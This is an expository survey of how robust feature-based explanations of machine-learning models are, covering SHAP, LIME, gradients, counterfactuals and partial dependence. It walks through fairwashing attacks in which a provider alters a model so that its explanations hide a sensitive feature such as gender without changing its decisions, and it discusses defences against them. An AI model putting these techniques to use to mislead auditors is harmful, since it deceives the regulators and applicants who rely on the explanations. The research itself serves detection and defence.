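# The robustness of feature-based explanations of machine learning models

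## What feature-based explanations are and what it means for them to be robust

A feature-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output in terms of features, the individual input variables such as a person's income or age, or one pixel of an image. Many accurate models, including deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complex for people to follow step by step, so developers, customers and regulators use these explanations to learn which inputs mattered. Most methods for producing them do not need access to the model's inner workings, because they run the model on a set of inputs, record the outputs and summarise how the two are related. An explanation is robust if it stays the same, or nearly the same, under changes that do not alter the model's decisions.

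Credit is a common example. A rejected applicant is entitled to an explanation, and in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) developed a way for their employer, the bank Wells Fargo, to identify the features responsible. Suppose a bank's model rejects someone who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could list a number for each feature, with income at the top. It could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. It could also show a short decision tree that gives almost the same answers as the model, or a curve of the average approval score against income. These explanations can all be accurate and still point to different features.

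### How the main methods work

A model takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns an output $f(x)$. In the loan case, $f(x)$ might be the estimated probability that the applicant repays. An attribution assigns each feature $x_i$ a number $\phi_i$ that represents the feature's contribution to that one output.

The cheapest attribution is the gradient,

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

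which measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the others stay fixed. It describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the case $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with a single feature. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lifts the output by about 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the one feature that produced the whole output look nearly irrelevant.

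LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, looks at a wider neighbourhood. It describes the input by a set of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text. It then makes altered copies by removing random subsets of those components, runs the model on every copy, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME picks the $g$ that minimises

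$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its description as a string of zeros and ones, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result short, and the weights are the attributions. The method can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the prediction for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

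SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them by the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

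where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ if all $d$ arrive in random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average change that $i$ makes on arrival.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one term per feature, only this division has three properties. The contributions and a base value sum to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution does not fall. The theorem takes $v$ as given, though, and someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing. Most models cannot run with a blank in place of income. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with values from background data, a set of reference inputs,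 and average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where the known features keep the applicant's values and the rest come from a reference input $x'$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, in which the replacement values have to be ones that tend to occur together with the known values. That is hard to estimate, so in practice many versions treat the features as independent and use the simpler average.

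A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The £30,000 and £45,000 above come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who find the altered input $x'$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $y'$ is the output the applicant wanted and $d(x,x')$ is the distance from the real application. The procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The suggested first choice of distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data. This distance tends to give answers that change only a few features.

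A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to the outputs of the complex one:

$$\arg\min_{g \in G} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(g(x_k), f(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the family of simple models on offer and $\ell$ penalises disagreement. LIME fits a surrogate around one applicant; a global surrogate covers all of them.

The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows the average effect of one feature. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) gives the estimate as

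$$\widehat{PD}(x_s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_s, x_{k,c}),$$

with $x_s$ the chosen value of the feature and $x_{k,c}$ the other features of person $k$. For income, the bank sets everybody's income to £20,000, leaves all else alone, averages the outputs, and repeats this at £25,000 and so on. Averaging can hide a good deal. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) contains a simulated case in which a feature matters through its interaction with another one, and the plot still suggests that on average it has no meaningful association with the prediction.

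### A Shapley calculation with two switches

Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature model small enough to work by hand. The features are switches with value 1 for on and 0 for off, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, so it outputs 1 only if both are on. The input to explain is $(1,1)$ and the baseline, which supplies the value of a missing feature, is $(0,0)$. The calculation needs four outputs:

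| Known features | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| switch 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| switch 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

Two orders of arrival are possible. If switch 1 arrives first, the input goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and the output does not move. If it arrives second, the input goes from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ and the output rises by 1. The average is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5,$$

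and by symmetry $\phi_2 = 0.5$. The two numbers sum to the output, as they should.

The attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, switch 1 is already on in the reference case, and the same arithmetic gives $\phi_1 = 0$ and $\phi_2 = 1$. Both results are correct, but the earlier one explains what turned the output on compared with having both switches off, while this one explains what turned it on compared with having only switch 1 on.

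The two middle rows of the table matter more for robustness. To explain an input with both switches on, SHAP queried the model with one on and one off. Suppose the switches are wired together, so that in use they always match. Then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are off-distribution, meaning unlike any input the model receives in use, and half of the model outputs used to compute the 0.5 come from them. Partial dependence also relies on such inputs. If half of the real cases are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$, its value for "switch 1 on" is the average of $f(1,1)$ and $f(1,0)$, even though the input $(1,0)$ never occurs. *iPDP* (2023) points out that partial dependence plots evaluate a model on unrealistic data points because they set one feature without regard to the others.

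Off-distribution queries can also be common with realistic data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) took 250 records from a census dataset and generated 5,000 altered copies of each by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the copies had physically impossible values, such as a negative capital gain. The share was similar whether the noise preserved the correlations between features (73.20%) or was independent for each feature (72.86%). This is probably because most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and adding symmetric noise to two zeros makes at least one of them negative about three times in four. The figure is specific to this dataset and this kind of noise.

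### Real data, the whole function and the mechanism

An explanation can depend on three things, and much of the argument over robustness turns on keeping them apart.

One is the model's behaviour on real data, meaning the outputs it gives for actual applicants. For the wired switches, the only real inputs are $(0,0)$, which gives 0, and $(1,1)$, which gives 1.

An explanation can also describe the model's function over all possible inputs, including $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. SHAP, LIME and partial dependence use outputs from this larger set, so changing the model's outputs on only those two inputs can change its attributions without changing any of its decisions on real data.

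The last is the mechanism, the internal computation by which the model turns an input into an output. Suppose one program for the switches checks switch 1 and stops if it is off, while another does the same starting with switch 2. When both switches are off, the first program reads only switch 1 and the second reads only switch 2. Their outputs agree on all four inputs, so an input-output explainer, whose result depends only on the function, gives the same explanation for both.

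Sarpong and Commey list this property among the standard axioms for attribution methods as implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive identical attributions. The gradient also has this property because its value depends only on $f$, although computing it usually requires access to the network. A few methods that pass a quantity backwards through a network's layers, such as guided backpropagation, lack it.

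Whether implementation invariance is desirable depends on what the recipient wants to know. Wachter and colleagues defend explanations that don't describe a model's internal logic, which may run to millions of variables and which companies have reasons to keep secret. In their view, a refused applicant can understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time without knowing that logic. This is a fair argument for an applicant who asks what to change, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know which considerations produced the refusal, because a method that ignores the mechanism by design cannot distinguish two models that compute the same outputs in different ways.

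In practice, too, models can agree more closely on one of the three than on another. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement by $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's scores that another's account for in a linear fit. The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for answers to the original prompts and 0.45 for the effect of deleting one sentence at a time, which is an attribution. Part of this gap reflects agreement on which answer is right, and among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher for the deletion effects than for the answers. Among the open models, attention patterns, which record how strongly a model weights each part of the text, had a median agreement of 0.90, but they predicted almost nothing about which deletions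 changed another model's answer ($r^2$ below 0.01).

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which two models, or a model and its surrogate, give the same prediction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses or computes. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank's model relies on postcode, and income is closely correlated with postcode. A surrogate that uses only income might match 95% of the model's decisions and still attribute them all to a feature that the model ignores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also notes that a surrogate can come close to a model's predictive performance without the same underlying reasoning. This allows fairwashing, which is the use of an explanation to make an unfair model look fair.

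Fidelity also depends on where one measures it. Burger fitted LIME-like surrogates to a small neural network around 50 inputs and measured error as the squared gap between the surrogate's and the network's predicted probabilities. The error averaged 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the inputs being explained. A surrogate can therefore score well overall and still fit poorly at the one point the applicant cares about. A surrogate with high fidelity to the model also may not capture the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found high-fidelity surrogates that predicted outcomes worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

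Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation against. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess the risk of reoffending. They also identify the assumptions behind existing tests, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

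The two switch programs are a counterexample to the assumption. If two models make the same decisions for different reasons, faithful accounts of their mechanisms should differ, and the test would wrongly fail a method that showed the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on the assumption, but do not endorse it. They also think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This standard seems sensible. The attribution of 0.5 to each switch is then faithful to the function but uninformative about the order in which a program reads the switches.

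### Three senses of robustness

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) sorts the research by what changes while the predictions stay the same or similar: the input, the model, or the settings of the explanation method.

Robustness to changes in the input means that two nearly identical applicants with the same decision get nearly identical explanations. A common measure is the largest change in the attributions within a small distance $r$ of the input,

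$$\sup_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\|,$$

which Sarpong and Commey call max-sensitivity. For present purposes $y$ should also receive the same decision as $x$.

Robustness to changes in the model is assessed by comparing $\phi(f, x)$ with $\phi(f', x)$, where $f'$ is another model that decides real cases as $f$ does. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) distinguish a small shift in a model's parameters from retraining on new data and from a new architecture, and note that researchers have mostly tested each method against the change they built it for. When Kostrzewa and Zięba tested methods for counterfactual explanations against the same eight types of change, guarantees for one type did not necessarily carry over to others. Robustness for such explanations usually has a practical meaning, such as whether a loan applicant who follows the explanation's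 advice still gets the loan after the bank has updated its model.

Robustness to the provider's choices concerns choices made by whoever supplies the explanation. The survey includes only a method's settings in this category, such as LIME's neighbourhood width, but a provider also picks the method, the background data and, where several counterfactuals exist, which one to show. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) illustrates the problem in credit refusals. Its formula compares a refused applicant with reference applicants who passed. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in score, but this does not show that the reference applicants were appropriate.

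Wachter and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would have given one Black student, with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and a change of race to white. When they divided each squared change by the feature's spread, the answer was a grade average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 and the same change of race. Only the distance measure differed between the two cases. The change of race revealed the model's bias, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

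Stability alone is not enough, because a bank that told every applicant "your income was too low" would have a perfectly stable explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) therefore sets two conditions: different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same model or decision, and different models or decisions should get different explanations. The first condition is hard to meet because methods often disagree. The second must allow exceptions, since two applicants can be refused for the same reason. Under these conditions, a changed explanation is not always an error, because a new model that uses different features should get a different explanation. The change becomes a problem when a recipient takes the explanation as evidence about decisions that stayed the same.

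### Accident and design

Explanations can change even when nobody is trying to change them. LIME draws its altered copies of an input at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described their method as fairly robust to sampling noise. In Burger's tests on 250 census records, changing the sampling procedure altered the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well they matched the model, so checking fidelity would not have revealed the difference. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes axioms for this setting, where the variations are small and not chosen to mislead.

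Deliberate manipulation exploits the same sensitivities. According to the 2021 survey, a change in the input or the model can come from an adversary as well as from new data or routine retraining. Accidental changes are more or less random, whereas a manipulator searches for one that produces the wanted explanation without altering the decisions. A method can therefore do well on a test that averages over random changes and still be open to manipulation by a determined provider. Max-sensitivity is closer to what such a provider could achieve, since it records the worst case in the neighbourhood, but it covers only changes to the input and gives no protection against a provider who alters the model or picks the background data.

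## Why a model's behaviour on real data does not fix its explanation

The two-switch model outputs 1 only when both switches are on, and with (0,0) as the baseline SHAP gives each switch an attribution of 0.5 for the input (1,1). Suppose again that the switches always match in real use. The provider now changes one output: for "first on, second off", the model returns 1 instead of 0. No real case has that form, so every real case gets the same output as before. The attributions change all the same:

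$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac12\,[f(1,1)-f(0,1)] = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 1,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[f(0,1)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac12\,[f(1,1)-f(1,0)] = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.$$

The attributions change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). Changing the output for "second on, first off" instead would have produced (0, 1), and outputs between 0 and 1 can produce any split between these two. Only the sum of the attributions stays at 1, because it depends only on the outputs for the two real inputs.

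With the changed output, the model is $f = x_1$, which ignores the second switch, so the new attributions of (1, 0) are correct. But a recipient would be wrong to treat them as a fact about the decisions on real data, because a model that depended equally on both switches made exactly the same decisions.

The general argument has three premises:

1. Many functions give the same outputs on all real inputs and differ elsewhere.
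2. The explanation method responds to the function elsewhere, and not only to its outputs on real inputs.
3. The provider can find, among the functions that agree on real inputs, one with the explanation it wants.

If all three hold, the provider can change the explanation and keep the decisions. Many functions clearly agree on the real inputs, because no amount of real data determines what a model does with inputs that never occur. SHAP, LIME and partial dependence depend on the model's outputs for such inputs. The gradient does too, because the slope at a real input depends on the outputs for neighbouring inputs, which may never occur. Most of the uncertainty is about how much freedom the provider has in practice and how closely the decisions stay the same.

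### A theorem about gradients

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a version of the argument for gradients. The proof assumes that real data lie on a smooth surface $S$, called a manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. For example, most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs of shoes occupy only a thin part of the space of all arrangements. Let $D$ be the number of features and $d$ the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on $S$.

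Take any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation $h^t$. The theorem guarantees a second classifier $\tilde g$ that agrees with $g$ everywhere on $S$ and whose gradient explanation $h_{\tilde g}$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(h_{\tilde g,i}(x)-h^t_i(x)\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

Both explanations are scaled so that each component lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Rescaling does not affect the relative importance of the features.

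The proof uses coordinates in which the first $d$ directions run along the surface and the other $D-d$ lead away from it. Near the surface, the new classifier is

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1,\dots,x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h^t_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\,x_i .$$

The coordinates $x_{d+1},\dots,x_D$ are all zero on the surface, so the added sum vanishes and the outputs match. But the slope in each direction away from the surface now equals the target value $h^t_i$. The rest of the proof joins these local pieces into one smooth function. The provider controls every slope except the $d$ along the surface. Each of these can differ from its target by at most 1, so the squared errors sum to at most $d$, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound. Anders and colleagues prove the same result for the gradient multiplied by the input, and for one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the prediction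 backwards through a network's layers to the input.

### When the bound is strong

The theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the ratio $d/D$ is smaller. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, two collections of small grey images of digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues estimated the data surface with 30 directions, because 30 were enough to reconstruct the images well. Each image has 784 pixels, so the ratio is about 0.04. The mean squared error is therefore at most about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2 per pixel on a scale one unit wide. Two unrelated explanations with components drawn uniformly from that scale would have a mean squared error of $1/6$, or about 0.17. So the theorem guarantees a real resemblance to the target for these images, provided that the estimate of 30 is roughly right.

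The theorem may give no useful guarantee for tabular data. If a credit application has 20 features and 15 of them can vary independently, the bound is 0.75, which is much larger than the error between unrelated explanations.

Tabular models may still be vulnerable, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a necessary one. Many tabular features take only a few values, which leaves gaps in the data where no real input exists. If a model codes gender as −1 or 1, its outputs at those two values do not determine its slope at either. A single spare direction can also be enough if it is useful for manipulation, as in the loan example that Anders and colleagues constructed.

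### Hiding gender behind income and taxes

A bank scores applicants by logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of features and converts it into a probability. The features are gender, coded 1 for men and −1 for women, with a weight of 0.9, and income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.1. Income can add at most 0.1 to the sum, so with a cut-off at a probability of 0.5, the model approves every man and refuses every woman. Anders and colleagues explain the model by the gradient of this sum with respect to the features. That gradient is the pair of weights, which makes the discrimination obvious.

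The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature, at first with a weight of zero. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so every applicant satisfies

$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0,$$

and the bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to its score without changing a single decision. With a multiple of 1,000, the weights on gender, income and taxes become

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \times (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000).$$

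For a man with an income of 0.5, and therefore taxes of 0.2, the contributions to the score are:

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.95 |

The two large financial terms cancel, leaving the original 0.05. Both models give −0.85 for a woman with the same income. But gender's share of the total size of the weights has fallen from 90% to 0.06%, while taxes now account for 71% and income for 29%. The example works even though the theorem's bound for $d = 2$ and $D = 3$ is $2/3$, which guarantees almost nothing.

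The trick has limits, because the number for gender never changed and only looks small beside the others. A recipient who added the income and taxes terms together would get 0.05 and see that gender decided the case. The trick would also work less well against some explanation methods. For a linear score, SHAP with averaged background data gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income would get zero for both income and taxes, and gender would stand out again. To shift the weight on gender itself, the bank would need a feature that duplicates gender, such as a title of Mr or Ms.

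The large weights also work only if taxes are an exact multiple of income. If a woman with an income of 0.5 had recorded taxes of 0.199 instead of 0.2, her score would rise from −0.85 to 0.15 and the bank would approve her. A multiple of 10 would make the model a hundred times less sensitive to such errors, but gender would then account for 6% of the total weight. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They used synthetic data because the licences of two real credit datasets barred them from publishing the results.

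### Training a network towards a chosen explanation

Nobody can write down the second classifier by hand for a deep network, so Anders and colleagues trained it. They started from an ordinary network $g$ and adjusted a copy $\tilde g$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x_i}\|g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\|^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{x_i}\|h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\|^2 .$$

The first sum keeps the outputs close to the original ones, the second pulls the explanation towards the target, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The target was a picture of the number 42, unrelated to any of the images.

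On test images, the similarity between the new explanations and the target was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percentage points, but it varied by dataset. Accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. These drops are small, but they mean that the models agreed only approximately, whereas the theorem has them agreeing exactly.

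Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that similar training works on much larger networks. They fine-tuned three standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and added a term to the usual training loss that rewarded a false heatmap. In one version, the heatmap had to highlight the frame of the picture, wherever the object was. They tested this on Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late layer, and the manipulation met their threshold for success on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. In a more ambitious version, they tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. When they targeted LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of test images for one network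 and almost never for another.

The manipulated networks lost about two percentage points of accuracy, and 3.1 points in the worst case. A two-point drop means at least 2% of decisions changed, and possibly more, since some changes may have corrected wrong answers.

Heo and colleagues also tested whether the training had changed what the networks relied on, which would make the new heatmaps accurate. In one manipulated network, they altered pixels in the order of importance given by each heatmap and tracked how quickly the prediction weakened. The original heatmap still identified the pixels that mattered almost as well as it had before the training, while the new heatmap did worse than a random order. This is good evidence that the training changed the explanation much more than the network's reliance on the pixels.

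SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false heatmap lowered the network's accuracy by around 10 percentage points, even when an answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five. It is probably harder to control the gradient at many points at once than at one.

In Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, the aim is closer to the bank's: to hide a sensitive feature such as gender, race or age. They took trained networks on four tabular datasets and retrained them with the loss

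$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{k,j}}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $x_{k,j}$ is the sensitive feature of person $k$ and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty flattens the model's response to small changes in that feature at the training points. For gender in a census dataset, the effect carried over to all six explanation methods they tried. SHAP had ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the retraining, and ranked it there for practically nobody afterwards. For LIME, the count fell from about 4,000 to 29.

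The retrained models still seemed to use the sensitive feature. They were more accurate than models in which Dimanov and colleagues had held the feature constant, and partial dependence plots showed that the output could still vary with it. A model's output can have a flat slope at both "female" and "male" and still jump sharply between the two. However, retraining also lowered accuracy on test data by 2 to 6 points and changed between 7% and 19% of the test predictions. By standard measures, some models became less unfair and others more unfair, with no consistent pattern. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a low attribution does not establish fairness, but weaker evidence that a provider can change the explanation without changing anything else.

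### Projecting the explanation onto the data

Since the manipulation works through directions that lead away from the data surface, one remedy is to remove those directions from the explanation. Anders and colleagues propose to replace the gradient $h_g(x)$ with

$$\hat h_g(x) = P\,h_g(x),$$

where $P$ projects onto the tangent space, the flat space of directions that run along the surface at $x$. Two classifiers that agree on the whole surface have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

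In the loan example, an applicant can move along the surface by changing gender, or by changing income and taxes together in the ratio 1 to 0.4. Projecting the original weights $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ onto these directions gives about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$. Projecting the manipulated weights $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ gives exactly the same result, because the component the bank added is perpendicular to the surface. Gender now has the largest weight in both cases, so the discrimination is visible again.

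Projecting explanations requires an estimate of the surface, however. For the simpler images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat patch through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The images in CIFAR10 were too far apart for that, so the researchers trained networks to learn the surface, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expected larger collections such as ImageNet to be difficult and to need a lot of computation. They also trained new networks to manipulate the projected explanations, but these explanations moved much less towards the target than ordinary ones did. The guarantee is exact only when $P$ is exact and the two classifiers agree everywhere on the surface. If the provider supplies the estimate of $P$, the recipient has to trust that as well.

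The projected explanation of the *original* model also gives taxes 0.034, although that model put a weight of zero on taxes.

### What it costs to use only real data

Researchers have tried to protect Shapley values in a similar way, by avoiding the impossible inputs that arise when SHAP replaces missing features independently. *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives an example from census data, in which this 2019 paper combines "never married" with the relationship "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) uses the term "off-manifold" for Shapley values that depend on such spliced inputs. The "on-manifold" alternative is the conditional version that Lundberg and Lee originally defined:

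$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for models built from decision trees, default to independent replacement instead.

The switches make the difference clear. Suppose that half of the real cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1), and take these as the background data. The average output is then 0.5, so the attributions for (1,1) have to sum to 0.5. Three models that agree on every real case get the following results:

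| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both switches | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Reads only switch 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Reads only switch 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With conditional replacement, if one switch is known to be on, the other is set to on too, so the calculation never uses an impossible input. A provider can no longer change the explanation by changing how the model behaves on such inputs. But for the model that reads only switch 1, the explanation now gives half of the credit to switch 2.

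When features determine each other exactly, no attribution method can have all three of these properties: it depends only on the model's outputs for real inputs, it gives zero to any feature the model does not use, and its attributions add up to the required total. Suppose a method has the first two. It must give the same attributions to the model that reads only switch 1 and the model that reads only switch 2, because their outputs for real inputs are identical. Switch 2 must get zero because the first model does not use it, and switch 1 must get zero because the second model does not use it. The attributions therefore sum to zero instead of the required 0.5.

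The same effect appears when features are less closely related. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome, with independent noise of equal size at each step. The best prediction uses $X_3$ alone, but the Shapley formula assigns it only 61% of the explained variance, with 28% going to $X_2$ and 11% to $X_1$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ receive a share because some of the orderings that the formula averages over add them before $X_3$, when they serve as proxies for it.

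*Shapley Sets* (2023) describes an open debate over whether this is a fault. One side holds that a feature with no effect on the model should get no credit. The other holds that an explanation should reflect the way a feature can act through others. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lender uses postcode as a substitute for race may want race to get credit even if it is not an input to the model. An applicant who was refused a loan needs an explanation that credits only the features the model uses, because a conditional attribution can lead them to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

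Some newer methods look for a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which fills in the missing features as an intervention would, but discards any completed input that falls outside a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X\in\mathcal Z\bigr].$$

The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features to those values rather than observing them. In Taufiq and colleagues' experiments, the results were less sensitive to correlations than those of conditional methods, and changes to the model outside $\mathcal Z$ did not affect them. The method helps when features are correlated but can still vary separately within the realistic region. Switches that always match cannot vary separately there, and the formula gives 0.25 to each switch in all three models,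 as conditional replacement does.

They also show that a plausible defence can give zero attribution to the only feature a model uses. The defence, proposed earlier, multiplies each output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, the density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. The product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of zero.

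*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses known database rules where possible, which avoids having to estimate a distribution. In its loan example, age determines a second column, life stage. For a rejected applicant aged 35, standard SHAP gives life stage the largest attribution, 0.23, but part of the calculation uses an impossible 35-year-old in the life stage "older". When the calculation respects the rule, the attribution for life stage drops to zero and age ranks first. The paper computes both results exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. In controlled tests with a known dominant feature, the paper's method identified that feature, while standard SHAP, conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap did not. But if the model reads the life-stage column, an attribution of zero reflects how the data arise, not what the model uses. Exact rules also cover only part of the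 problem, since many features are related without one determining the other.

### Impossibility theorems for attributions

The manipulations so far keep real outputs fixed and change the attributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also consider the reverse case, where models behave differently but have the same attributions. They ask whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model responds to a moderate change in one feature, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval.

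Their result covers every method whose attributions sum to the difference between the output and its average over the background data, and which treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. Let sensitivity be the chance that a test based on the attribution detects a certain behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent, each in the worst case over the models under consideration. Then

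$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is what one could achieve by tossing a coin.

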